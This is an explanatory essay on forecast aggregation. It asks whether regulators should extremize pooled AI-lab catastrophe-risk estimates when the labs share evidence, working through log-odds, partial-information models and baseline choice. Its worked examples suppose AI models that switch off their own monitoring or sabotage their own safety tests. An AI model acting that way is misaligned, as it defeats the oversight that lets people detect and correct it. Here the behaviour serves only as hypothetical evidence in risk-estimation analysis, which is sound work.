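# Whether to extremize pooled AI risk estimates when the labs share most of their evidence

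## What extremizing is and what it assumes

Forecast aggregation means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. AI safety needs it when several labs each estimate the chance that a planned step, such as letting a new model run its own training experiments unsupervised, ends in catastrophe, and a regulator or a board has to act on one number. Forecasting researchers have found that the obvious method, averaging, often gives a probability too close to 50%, and that the average scores better after it is moved towards 0% or 100%, an adjustment they call extremizing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team used extremizing to win a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes a 35% gain over plain averaging to it.

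The argument for extremizing is that each forecaster knows something the others do not. Rival AI labs read the same papers and run similar evaluations of their models, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to their pooled estimates.

### Terms

Odds express a probability p as the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On that scale, 50% is 0, 80% is about 1.39 and 20% is about −1.39.

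Log-odds are convenient because the effects of independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. If a test result is twice as likely when the event will happen as when it won't, the odds double under Bayes' rule, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. A second, independent result of the same strength adds another 0.69.

The prior is the probability that everyone would give before looking at any evidence about the particular case. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where all parties might agree on a base rate of 10% a day. A pooled estimate combines several forecasters' probabilities for the same event into one. If three labs say 2%, 5% and 10%, their simple average of 5.7% is one possible pooled estimate.

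Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. About 70% of the events they put at 70% should come true (Peng, Luo and colleagues, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 2026). Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain there every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

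Shared evidence is evidence that every lab in the pool has used in its estimate, such as a published study that all of them took into account. Private evidence is evidence about the common question that only one lab has used, such as an incident log it kept internal. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, point out that two forecasters with access to the same material may use different parts of it. A paper available to every lab is therefore still private evidence if only one lab used it.

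Plenty of evidence is held by more than one lab but not by all of them. The model in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) has a separate packet of evidence for every possible group of experts. With three labs, that makes seven packets: one for each lab alone, one for each pair, and one that all three hold. The person who pools the forecasts usually sees only the labs' three percentages, not the packets.

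### The formula

The standard method takes each forecaster's log-odds, averages them, multiplies the average by a number d, and converts the result back into a probability. For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the pooled estimate p̂ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} \;=\; d\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, so multiplying the average by d is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power d. Much of the appeal of the version that Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* is that this one number, the extremizing factor, controls the whole adjustment. At d = 1 the average doesn't change. Above 1 the formula extremizes, pushing the estimate away from 50%, where log-odds are zero. Between 0 and 1 it anti-extremizes,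 pulling the estimate back toward 50%. One can also measure the push from another baseline.

For the three labs at 2%, 5% and 10%, the odds are 1 to 49, 1 to 19 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 20.3, a probability of 4.7%. With d = 2, the odds become about 1 to 412, or 0.24%. Extremizing moves estimates away from 50%, so it makes a small risk estimate smaller rather than more alarming, here by a factor of nearly twenty. A regulator with the same three reports might well allow the step at 0.24% and forbid it at 4.7%.

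(The formula also breaks if any lab says exactly 0% or 100%, since the log-odds are then infinite. In practice someone has to cap such answers first.)

### The two-headed coin

Whether d should be 1, 2 or something else depends on where the forecasts came from, as an example from Satopää and colleagues' paper on information diversity shows. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. Two observers each see one flip of the drawn coin come up heads, and each reports the probability that the coin is two-headed.

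The prior odds are 1 to 1. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair coin does so half the time, so seeing heads doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed to 2 to 1. Each observer therefore correctly reports a probability of 2/3.

If both observers watched the same flip, the second report adds nothing to the first, and the right pooled answer is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, there have been two heads, so the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the right pooled answer is 4/5.

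Each report has log-odds of ln 2, about 0.69, and so does the average of the two. The same-flip answer of 2/3 is that average times 1, so d = 1. The different-flips answer of 4/5 has log-odds of ln 4, about 1.39, which is the average times 2, so d = 2. The gap widens with more observers. Five people who all saw heads on five separate flips should get d = 5 and a pooled answer of 97%, while five people who watched one flip together should stay at 2/3.

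Over 800 draws from the basket, about 400 produce the two-headed coin and 400 the fair one. A single observer sees heads in all of the first 400 cases and about 200 of the others. The coin is two-headed in 400 of those 600 cases, so a report of 2/3 is calibrated. Two separate flips both come up heads in all of the first 400 cases and about 100 of the others, so when both observers report 2/3, the coin is two-headed in 400 of 500 cases, or 80%. The average of their reports is still 2/3, which is underconfident. Satopää and colleagues treat this as a general property of averaging, which gives forecasts too close to one half even when every individual forecast is calibrated.

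The person pooling the estimates receives the same two numbers, 2/3 and 2/3, whether there was one flip or two, and so cannot tell which from the numbers alone. They have to either know how the observers got their evidence or make an assumption about it.

Knowing that the evidence is private does not quite settle the matter either. Satopää and colleagues add a second example, given here with numbers in place of their letters for the probabilities. The world is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D. The event has an 80% chance in state A, 60% in B and in C, and 20% in D. One forecaster learns only whether the state is one of A and B, and the other learns only whether it is one of A and C. The true state is A. The first forecaster averages the chances in A and B and reports 70%. The second averages those in A and C and also reports 70%. Someone who had both clues would know the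 state was A and say 80%.

If the chances are instead 60% in A, 80% in B and in C, and zero in D, both forecasters still report 70%, but the right pooled answer is 60%, which is below both reports. Measured from 50%, the right factor is about 1.6 with the original chances and about 0.5 with the changed ones. Yet in both versions each clue is entirely private, and knowing one gives no information about the other.

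The evidence from the coin flips adds up because the flips are independent once one knows which coin is in play, so each flip carries the same weight whatever the other showed. With the four states, the weight of one clue depends on the other. Something like this could easily happen between labs. One lab may know that a model can switch off its own monitoring, and another that similar models tend to try when they can. Either fact alone might move an estimate only a little, while both together might move it a lot. Extremizing by a fixed d assumes that the labs' evidence adds up the way coin flips do, which is a stronger assumption than that the labs know different things.

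### The argument from partial ignorance

The usual justification for extremizing comes from Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. A sensible forecaster knows that other people have evidence she has not seen, and she keeps her estimate moderate on that account. The observer of one coin flip stops at 2/3 because she has not seen any other flips. Her caution is right for her. A person who hears from many such forecasters is in a better position than any of them, since together they have seen more, but averaging their numbers keeps every bit of the caution they each applied alone. The median has the same problem, and so does the mean of the log-odds. Baron and colleagues' illustration, which Lichtendahl and colleagues quote as the main justification for extremizing, is a group in which every forecaster says 0.6 on different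 information: "someone who knew all of this would have a right to much higher confidence." (Their other reason for extremizing concerns random error near the ends of the probability scale.)

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper by much of the same team, makes the argument by separating irreducible uncertainty, which nobody in the group could remove, from personal uncertainty, which comes from one person's ignorance. Exchange rates have little personal uncertainty, since experts predict them about as well as an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*. A rigged election in an obscure country has a lot, because somebody knows the result and most people do not. Only personal uncertainty gives a reason to extremize, because only it shrinks when people pool their knowledge.

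Their discussion also contains a simpler mechanism that is easy to confuse with the coin case. Some members of a large crowd know nothing about a given question and answer 50%. If half the crowd does this and the informed half answers 90%, the average log-odds correspond to 75%, and extremizing with d = 2 restores the 90%. This is correct even if every informed person read the same newspaper article, because it only undoes the dilution from the uninformed answers. That is a good reason to extremize the forecasts of a crowd of volunteers answering questions about dozens of countries. It is a much weaker reason for a pool of AI labs, since none of them answers 50% out of ignorance. The argument for extremizing the labs' estimates has to rest on the labs having different evidence that adds up.

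Tetlock gives an example closer to the labs' situation than a coin. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, advisers gave President Obama probabilities from about 35% to 95% that bin Laden was there, with a median around 75%. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015), Tetlock asks what the president should have concluded if all of them had said 75%. If the advisers had shared all their information beforehand, they would be intellectual clones of one another, and the answer would be 75%. If one relied on satellite images, another on broken codes, another on spies and another on phone data, the answer would be higher, but Tetlock calls it "mathematically indeterminate" without more information. For four advisers at 3 to 1, starting from even odds and with evidence that adds like coin flips, the formula gives 81 to 1, or almost 99%. If their evidence partly overlapped, the answer would fall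 somewhere between 75% and that figure. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, his rule of thumb is to extremize in proportion to the diversity of viewpoints.

As with the coin, agreement among forecasters doesn't show whether they share evidence. Identical numbers may well be a sign of identical evidence, and Ungar and colleagues lean toward that reading when they remark that one could argue for not extremizing at all if all the forecasters give the same number. But Tetlock's advisers also give identical numbers, and their pooled forecast should be extremized a lot because they work in silos with different evidence.

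The three labs put the risk at 2%, 5% and 10%. If they have in effect all watched the same flip, d is 1 and the pooled estimate is 4.7%. If each has watched a separate flip, d is 3, and extremizing from 50% lowers the estimate to roughly 0.012%, about one chance in 8,400. Labs with exactly the same evidence and the same way of reading it would not differ by a factor of five. But the difference could come from judgement rather than evidence, so it doesn't show which of the two coin cases the labs are closer to.

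## How the right amount of extremizing falls as evidence overlaps

Real labs probably share some, but not all, of their evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states the general rule that the less experts' evidence overlaps, the more one should extremize. Calculating how much to extremize requires a model of who has which evidence, such as the Gaussian partial information model in Satopää and colleagues' paper on information diversity.

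### A pool of small pieces of evidence

The model starts from a pool of very many small pieces of evidence. Each piece is equally likely to count for or against the event, independently of the rest. The event happens if and only if the whole pool adds up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees some of the pieces, adds them up, and works out how likely the total is to be above zero once the unseen pieces are included. Each forecaster sees a share δ (delta) of the pool, and the overlap λ (lambda) is the fraction of those pieces that another forecaster also sees.

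In a pool of 10,000 pieces, each worth +1 or −1, a lab with δ = 0.3 sees 3,000. If 1,450 of those point towards a catastrophe and 1,550 point away from one, they total −100, and a catastrophe requires the other 7,000 to add up to more than +100. Sums of many independent pieces follow a bell curve, which for these 7,000 has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √7,000, or about 84. Their sum would have to be more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the lab estimates the probability of a catastrophe at about 12%.

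The lab's 12% has a probit score of −1.2. The probit score of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that share of the area under the curve to its left. A probability of 50% has a score of 0, 5% has a score of −1.64, and 95% has a score of +1.64. Averaging probit scores gives nearly the same result as averaging log-odds, and Satopää and colleagues prefer probit scores because the algebra is simpler.

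### What the reports leave out

Suppose four labs each see 3,000 pieces of evidence and λ = 0.9, so any two labs have 2,700 pieces in common. In the simplest arrangement, all four have the same 2,700 and each has another 300 to itself, for a total of 3,900 pieces. All four labs report a 12% risk.

Someone who could inspect all the labs' evidence would add up the 3,900 pieces, counting each once. The paper's name for the resulting estimate is the oracular aggregator. If the common pieces add up to −100 and each lab's private pieces cancel out, the total is −100 and the right answer is 10%. If the common pieces add up to −80 and each lab's private pieces to −20, the total is −160 and the right answer is 2%. In both cases, every lab's own total is −100 and every lab reports 12%.

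A regulator who sees only the four reports can't tell these cases apart. The best she can do is to weigh every way the evidence could have produced those reports, which gives what the paper calls the revealed aggregator. Here her expected total is −108 and her pooled estimate is 9.4%. (With no overlap or complete overlap, the two aggregators agree, because the reports then leave nothing to disentangle.)

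Only the revealed aggregator is of practical use, and it has a simple formula if every forecaster has the same δ and every pair has the same λ. One averages the N forecasters' probit scores and multiplies the average by

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-\delta\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{N}{(N-1)\lambda+1}$$

The quantity γ (gamma) is the expected total of everyone's evidence divided by the average lab's total. For four labs with 90% overlap, γ is 4/3.7, or about 1.08, which is why −100 became −108. Survey statisticians use the same formula to calculate how many independent estimates N correlated ones are worth, so the four labs are worth about 1.08 independent labs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to work by Kish in 1965.

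The square roots account for evidence that none of the reports reflect. The more of the available evidence the reports cover, the less able the rest is to outweigh a given total.

### The ratio for four labs

Adding a fourth lab at 5% to the earlier three (2%, 5% and 10%) gives an average probit score of −1.66, which corresponds to a probability of 4.9%. The table applies the formula to these four reports with δ = 0.3, pushing the pooled estimate away from 50%.

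| Overlap λ | γ | Ratio α | Pooled estimate | Similar d on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 3.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 1.1% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.11% | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.11 | 2.90 | about 1 in 1.3 million | 4.7 |

The last column is included because a ratio on the probit scale is not interchangeable with the extremizing factor d. The two are nearly equal for probabilities near 50%, but for small probabilities the same multiplier moves an estimate further when applied on the probit scale than when used as d.

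As overlap falls, the ratio climbs slowly at first and then fast. Going from complete overlap to 90% adds only 0.10, while going from 50% to 30% adds 1.04. The climb speeds up because the regulator's expected total moves further from zero while the standard deviation of what she still doesn't know shrinks. In the example where four labs all report 12%, each with a total of −100, lowering the overlap from 90% to 50% to 30% moves her expected total from −108 to −160 to −211 and cuts the standard deviation from 82 to 72 to 61. Her probit score is the expected total divided by the standard deviation, so it goes from −1.3 to −2.2 to −3.5. The bell curve thins out very quickly at that distance, so the pooled estimate drops from 9.4% to 1.3% to 0.026%.

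Because the remainder shrinks, the ratio can also exceed the number of forecasters, which never happens with coin flips. Four labs with no overlap get a ratio of 4.9 when δ = 0.1. When δ = 0.25, they hold all the evidence between them, so the pooled estimate is certain. The model produces these results because it assumes that the evidence is finite and fully determines the answer, which is a reason to distrust the bottom rows of the table more than the top ones.

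At 90% overlap the model hardly extremizes at all, even with more labs. Twenty labs with the same δ and λ would give a ratio of 1.13, and no number of labs could raise it above 1.14. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling in a different model, where AI agents report on one noisy source. Their pooled report can't be more precise than the source, however many agents there are, and the contribution of the m-th agent shrinks roughly as 1/m².

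δ also has little effect at that overlap. The ratio is 1.09 if each lab uses a tenth of the evidence and 1.15 if each uses six tenths. Misjudging the overlap has a large effect. A regulator who assumes 50% overlap when the true figure is 90% will announce a risk of 0.11% when the model supports 3.4%, about thirty times too low.

### Small pushes and large ones

Satopää and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't require equal forecasters or equal overlaps. They consider the ratio by which one would have to multiply the average to get the answer of someone who has all the forecasters' evidence. This ideal ratio varies from case to case because it depends on what the evidence happens to be, and it is negative when the full evidence points the other way from the average. They show that the ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric like a bell curve but has much heavier tails,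 and that the centre of the distribution is above 1 unless all the forecasters have the same information.

The ideal answer therefore lies further from 50% than the average does in more than half of cases, so a small enough push away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt. The paper states the condition as forecasters having different amounts of information. A broader reading is supported by the proof in an earlier version, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). The centre is also above 1 when two labs use equal amounts of different evidence.

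But the chance may be only slightly more than half. For the four labs with δ = 0.3 and λ = 0.9, arranged as above, the proof's formulas give a centre of 1.16 and a 59% chance that the ideal ratio exceeds 1. Multiplying the average by 1.1 brings it closer to the ideal probit score in 57% of cases. Doubling it brings it closer in only 32% and moves it further away in the other 68%. Satopää and colleagues conclude from their result that extremizing is "almost certainly called for", but a 59% chance is too low to support that conclusion for forecasters who share this much evidence.

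### Which conditions the labs meet

According to the paper, one should expect to extremize more when there are more forecasters, more subject-matter expertise or more human diversity, and less when forecasters collaborate, share resources or face a hard problem.

There are only a handful of frontier labs, and with high overlap a larger number would add little anyway.

Expertise is the one condition that seems to argue for a big push, since nobody knows more about these systems than the labs do. In the model, expertise means a higher δ, which raises the ratio if λ stays the same. It can't always stay the same, though, because people who each know most of what there is to know must know many of the same things. By the paper's formula, four labs with δ = 0.3 could have an overlap as low as 0.22, but four labs with δ = 0.8 could not go below 0.92. (The formula assumes that whatever two labs both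 know, all four know. If pairs of labs can share evidence that the others lack, the lower limits are 0.11 and 0.75.)

Results from the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won support this. Satopää and colleagues observed that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, the tournament's top performers, often needed little or no extremizing. They also found that forecasts appeared to need less extremizing when the forecasters claimed more expertise. The labs' expertise is therefore probably a reason to extremize less, at least if they acquired it from the same literature.

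Because the labs share so much evidence, their risk estimates seem to lack diversity, and they may become even less diverse if the labs use their own models to help write them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies in which different language models made correlated errors, with stronger correlation among more capable models. Peng and colleagues note that weaker but more diverse models can add a good deal of information to a pool. A regulator might learn more from a less skilled outside forecaster with different evidence than from a fifth lab.

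Rival labs don't agree on a risk estimate together, as a team of superforecasters might, which is a reason to extremize their pooled estimate more. But they draw on a shared body of published research, and that overlap favors extremizing less. The paper's advice is to average forecasts that rest on very similar sources and to reserve the more extreme methods for people who have deliberately studied separate ones.

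Whether an unprecedented step in AI development will end in catastrophe is a very hard question. Each forecaster has little of the evidence that would settle it (a low δ), so even if forecasters have quite different evidence, their combined evidence doesn't justify much confidence.

### What the model takes for granted

In the model, an event happens when the pool adds up to more than zero, so every event has a prior of 50%. For a catastrophe with a much lower prior, extremizing would have to push estimates away from a point other than 50%. The four labs' estimates fit the 50% assumption badly. In the model, a lab that uses 30% of the evidence should estimate 5% or less in fewer than one case in a hundred. The four labs all estimate 10% or less, so they either have far more than 30% of the evidence or did not start from 50%.

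The model also requires forecasters to be calibrated. Nobody can check this for catastrophe estimates as they would for weather forecasts, because there is no series of past cases to count. The model also attributes every difference between forecasts to differences in the forecasters' information, so it doesn't account for error.

The general version of the model lets overlap differ between pairs of labs, which matters when one lab shares much less evidence than the others. Suppose three labs overlap by 90% with one another, a fourth overlaps by only 30% with each of them, and all four have δ = 0.3. The general formula gives the fourth lab a weight of about 0.75 and each of the others about 0.28, so the fourth counts for nearly as much as the other three together. The symmetric formula would weight all four equally and lose most of what the fourth lab knows.

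The hardest practical problem is that the regulator does not know δ or λ. The appendix to the earlier version of the paper gives a way to estimate both from the forecasts for a single event, by finding the values that make those forecasts most probable. This is possible because better-informed forecasters tend to end up further from 50%, and forecasters who share a lot of evidence tend to report similar numbers. The method did somewhat better than averaging on tournament questions with at least 17 forecasters each.

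For the labs at 2%, 5%, 5% and 10%, the method gives δ = 0.74, λ = 0.96, a ratio of 1.07 and a pooled estimate of 3.8%. That estimate looks sensible but has little support, because the method fits two unknowns to only two numbers, the distance of the reports' average from 50% and their spread. That leaves no data to test the fit. The high δ comes entirely from the assumed 50% prior, under which four low estimates imply that the labs know a great deal. Labs that started from a low prior and learned little could have reported the same numbers.

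*Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework* (Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues, 2016) states that the parameters "cannot consistently be estimated" when each forecaster gives one forecast of a single event. In the paper's example, two forecasters say 60% and 80%. The simple average is 70%. The Gaussian model gives 81% if each forecaster has half of the evidence and the overlap is 50%, and adding the log-odds as if the evidence were entirely separate gives 86%. The paper treats the choice among such figures as a practical matter that mathematics can't settle.

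### Estimating overlap from many forecasts

The solution is to have the same forecasters answer more than one question. In *Partial Information Framework*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015) estimate δ for each forecaster and the overlap for each pair from forecasts on at least two related events, without needing to know how any of the events turned out. This is a large advantage for catastrophe estimates, because methods that learn the extremizing factor from past results need outcomes that nobody has.

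The method converts each forecast to a probit score and looks at how the scores vary across questions. A calibrated forecaster who knows nothing gives the prior every time, and the more she knows, the further her forecasts tend to move towards 0% or 100%. The variance of a forecaster's scores therefore measures how much she knows, and the covariance of two forecasters' scores measures how much of their knowledge they share. These raw estimates are noisy and may imply an impossible division of evidence, so the method replaces them with the nearest set of possible values. It also estimates a separate prior for each question instead of assuming 50%.

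The method needs at least two questions, and the analysis used between 49 and 60, depending on how long before the deadline the forecasts were taken. It covered the hundred most active forecasters from the second year of the tournament, with between 42% and 51% of the answers missing. The estimates were consistent with what the organisers already knew about the participants. Superforecasters had an average δ of 0.80, against 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people working alone. Among the five most active forecasters, the two who belonged to the same team had a relatively high overlap.

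The method's error was about 21% lower than that of averaging the log-odds for forecasts made 30 to 60 days before the deadline, but only about 2% lower for forecasts made 90 to 120 days before. One of several explanations Satopää and colleagues offer is that, so far ahead, the forecasters had little useful information even as a group. An estimate of catastrophic risk probably resembles the earlier forecasts more than the later ones.

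For four labs, there are ten quantities to estimate: four values of δ and six overlaps. A regulator could collect suitable data by asking all four labs the same few dozen questions, such as whether a particular model will pass a capability threshold by a given date. But the method treats variation in forecasts as knowledge, so an overconfident lab whose forecasts swing between extremes would look well informed. The labs' overlap on these questions may also differ from the overlap in their evidence about catastrophe. They could share nearly all their evidence when forecasting public benchmarks, but much less when the answer depends on incidents inside their own systems.

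## Which baseline to push away from, and how common evidence is counted twice

The Gaussian model and the standard formula both push estimates away from 50%, which may be the wrong direction for a small risk. Suppose the labs' average is 5%. If they started at 20% and reassuring test results brought them down to 5%, a regulator who combines their separate reasons for reassurance should end up below 5%. If they started at 1% and warning signs brought them up to 5%, she should end up above 5% after combining the warning signs.

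### The direction of the push

To extremize from any baseline, one takes the distance between the average log-odds and the baseline's log-odds and multiplies it by d. With b for the baseline and L̄ for the average, both in log-odds, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat L \;=\; b + d\,(\bar L - b)$$

At b = 0, which is 50%, this is the standard formula.

An average of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. Pushing it away from 50% by a factor of d = 1.5 gives −4.42, or 1.2%. If the baseline is instead a prior of 1%, which has log-odds of −4.60, the average lies 1.65 above it. Multiplying that distance by 1.5 gives 2.48, so the pooled estimate is −2.12, or 10.7%. If the baseline is a prior of 20%, the average lies 1.56 below it, and the same factor gives −3.72, or 2.4%.

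| Baseline | d = 1.2 | d = 1.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 73.5% |

If a regulator knows that the prior was 1%, but not whether d should be 1.2 or 2, her estimate could be 6.8% or 21.5%. This is a threefold range, but she at least knows that the labs' average is too low. If she knows that d is 1.5, but not whether to push away from 1% or 50%, her estimate could be 10.7% or 1.2%. This range is ninefold, and she can't tell whether the average is too low or too high. The problem mostly goes away for events with priors near 50%, because 50% is then close to the true baseline.

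Lichtendahl and colleagues say a pooled estimate extremizes the average forecast if the average lies between the prior and the pooled estimate, regardless of where 50% falls. They object that a prior of 50% is unrealistic for many events. A 2017 draft of their paper gives the example of rain in Phoenix on June 13, when it rains one year in a hundred. If two forecasters both say 5% for that day, each has seen something that made rain about five times as likely. Pushing their average away from 50% would lower it below 5%, even though both forecasters' evidence points toward rain.

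Their explanation of why averages need extremizing also involves the prior. Every forecaster starts from it, so adding up k forecasts on the log-odds scale counts the prior k times instead of once. Removing the k−1 extra copies gives the same answer as pushing the average away from the prior, rather than from 50%, with d = k.

The same definition appears in work on forecasts of quantities, such as sales or growth rates, which have no 50% point to push away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the marginal mean, which is what someone with no information about the particular case would forecast.

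The baseline also matters in a medical example from Satopää (2017), *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. One doctor looks at a patient's scan and another at a blood test. Neither finds anything wrong, and each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. Satopää argues that someone with both results should go above 90%, which is right because both results were good news. If the two tests are independent given the patient's health, and 80% of such patients are healthy, the reports combine to about 95%. But if 95% of such patients are healthy, a doctor who says 90% must have seen something mildly worrying, and two such reports combine to 81%.

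The baseline has to be the probability the forecasters started from, which the person pooling the forecasts can get wrong. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, asked participants to estimate the biases of 72 coins and controlled what information each participant received. The estimates tended to shift towards 50%, and Palley and Soll suspect that some participants came in believing that coins are fair. Weather records supply a base rate for Phoenix, but there is no such record for letting a new model run its own training experiments, and the labs may well start from different priors. In that case the regulator should push away from the average of their prior log-odds, because that is the part of the average report that does not come from evidence.

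### The double count

In the table's last row, d = 2 turns an average of 5% into 73.5%. To move from a prior of 0.1% to 5%, the labs' evidence must have multiplied the odds by about fifty. Doubling the distance from the prior multiplies the odds by fifty again, which is correct only if the labs reached 5% on separate evidence. If they all relied on the same papers, doubling the distance counts the same evidence twice.

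Splitting each lab's estimate into its parts shows exactly where this happens. Let π be the prior log-odds, s the amount by which the shared evidence moves them, and tᵢ the further amount by which lab i's private evidence moves them. Assume that the private parts are independent of one another once one knows the outcome and the shared evidence, as the separate coin flips were. Lab i then reports

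$$L_i = \pi + s + t_i$$

and someone who had all the evidence of all k labs would say

$$L^{*} = \pi + s + \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i$$

The average of the reports is

$$\bar L = \pi + s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i$$

The average contains the prior once and the shared evidence once, which is correct. It contains only 1/k of the private evidence, because it divides each lab's contribution by the number of labs. Extremizing about the prior changes both kinds of evidence together:

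$$\pi + d\,(\bar L-\pi) \;=\; \pi + d\,s + \frac{d}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i$$

Setting d = k gives the private evidence its full weight, but it also counts the shared evidence k times. A smaller d still counts the shared evidence d times and gives the private evidence less than its full weight.

The remedy is to push away from π + s, the estimate that the common evidence alone supports. The distance from there to the average is entirely private evidence, so multiplying it by k restores that evidence to full weight without changing s.

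### Four labs and one published study

Suppose four labs share a prior of 1%. All four have read a published study in which similar models sabotaged their own safety tests. The study adds 1.5 to each lab's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Each lab also has internal test results, which add 0.4 at the first lab, 0.2 at the second and 0.1 at the third. The fourth lab's results are mildly reassuring and subtract 0.1.

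The prior's log-odds are −4.60. The study, which is the common evidence, raises them to −3.10, or 4.3%. After adding their own results, the labs report 6.3%, 5.2%, 4.8% and 3.9%. Their average log-odds are −2.95, or 5.0%. Together, the labs' private results would add 0.6 to the log-odds, so someone who had all the evidence would be at −3.10 + 0.6 = −2.50, or 7.6%.

The right answer is higher than all four reports, even though one lab's private evidence suggests lower risk. Each lab knows only its own internal results, and three of the four sets suggest higher risk. The table gives the factor d that would produce 7.6% from each baseline, and the result of setting d = 4 because there are four labs.

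| Baseline | d that gives 7.6% | Result of d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| Original prior, 1% | 1.27 | 88% |
| Common evidence alone, 4.3% | 4 | 7.6% |

Whether the correct adjustment counts as extremizing depends on the baseline. It moves the pooled estimate towards 50%, but slightly away from the original prior, and away from the common-evidence baseline by a factor equal to the number of labs. Advice to extremize by a factor of 1.27 or 4 is therefore meaningless without a stated baseline. The 88% estimate comes from counting one published study four times.

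Only the common-evidence baseline has a factor that stays the same from case to case. Suppose the study had been a little more alarming and added 1.8, while the labs' own results were mostly reassuring and added 0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The labs would still report 6.3%, 5.2%, 4.8% and 3.9%. But the common evidence alone would now support 5.8%, the private evidence would add up to −0.6, and the right answer would be 3.2%, below every report. The correct factor d would be 0.73 from the original prior and 1.15 from 50%, but still 4 from the common-evidence baseline. The regulator who was right to anti-extremize from 50% in the original case would be wrong to do it here.

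The four reports and the prior are identical in these two cases, so a regulator cannot calculate from them alone whether the risk is 7.6% or 3.2%. She also needs the common-evidence estimate, which she can get only by asking the labs further questions or reading the common evidence herself. It has to be fairly accurate, because with four labs, an error of 0.1 in this baseline's log-odds moves the pooled log-odds by 0.3 in the opposite direction. Raising the baseline from 4.3% to 5.8% therefore more than halves the pooled estimate.

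The rule d = k also assumes that every piece of evidence is known either to all the labs or to only one. Satopää's paper gives a messier example with three forecasters and five pieces of information. All three forecasters know one piece, two of them know another, and each of the remaining three pieces is known to only one forecaster. Averaging gives full weight to the common piece, two-thirds weight to the piece two forecasters know, and one-third weight to each of the others. Pushing away from the common-evidence baseline with d = 3 raises the pieces known to one forecaster to full weight, but counts the piece known to two forecasters twice. When labs share evidence in pairs, through a joint evaluation or a common contractor, the factor needs to be smaller than the number of labs.

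### What is wrong with the plain average

By this derivation, the plain average gives shared evidence the right weight and private evidence too little. Other work on forecast aggregation instead describes the fault as too much weight on shared evidence. Satopää attributes that view to Palley and Soll, among others, and replies that it is "not an entirely accurate explanation". The two sides model the effect of evidence differently.

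In Palley and Soll's model, everyone estimates the same unknown quantity from noisy measurements of it. Suppose four labs want to know how often an AI model disables its monitoring when it gets the chance. Their common information, including their prior, is equivalent to 30 trials in which the model did this 3 times, or 10%. Each lab has also run 10 private trials, and across those 40 trials the model did it 8 times, or 20%. Each lab combines the common information with its own trials, so 30 of the 40 trials behind its estimate are shared. The average of the four estimates is 12.5%. Someone with all 70 trials would estimate 11 in 70, or 15.7%.

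The average gives the common information a weight of 30/40, or 75%, when the right weight is 30/70, or 43%. In general, if the common information is worth m trials and each of n judges has ℓ private ones, the average gives the common information a weight of m/(m+ℓ) instead of m/(m+nℓ). Adding judges doesn't reduce this weight. If the true rate is 20%, the average of a million such labs would still be close to 12.5%, because each lab's estimate gives the same 30 trials 75% of the weight. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes that shared information can bias the mean even of a large and skilled crowd.

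Satopää's counterexample has two experts and three interns. The interns make independent predictions, each from a different piece of information about an outcome whose average value is zero, and the best forecast is the sum of the three predictions. One intern briefs both experts, and each of the other two briefs a different expert, so each expert reports the common intern's prediction plus her own intern's. The average of the two reports contains the common prediction in full and half of each private one, so it gives no prediction more weight than the best forecast does.

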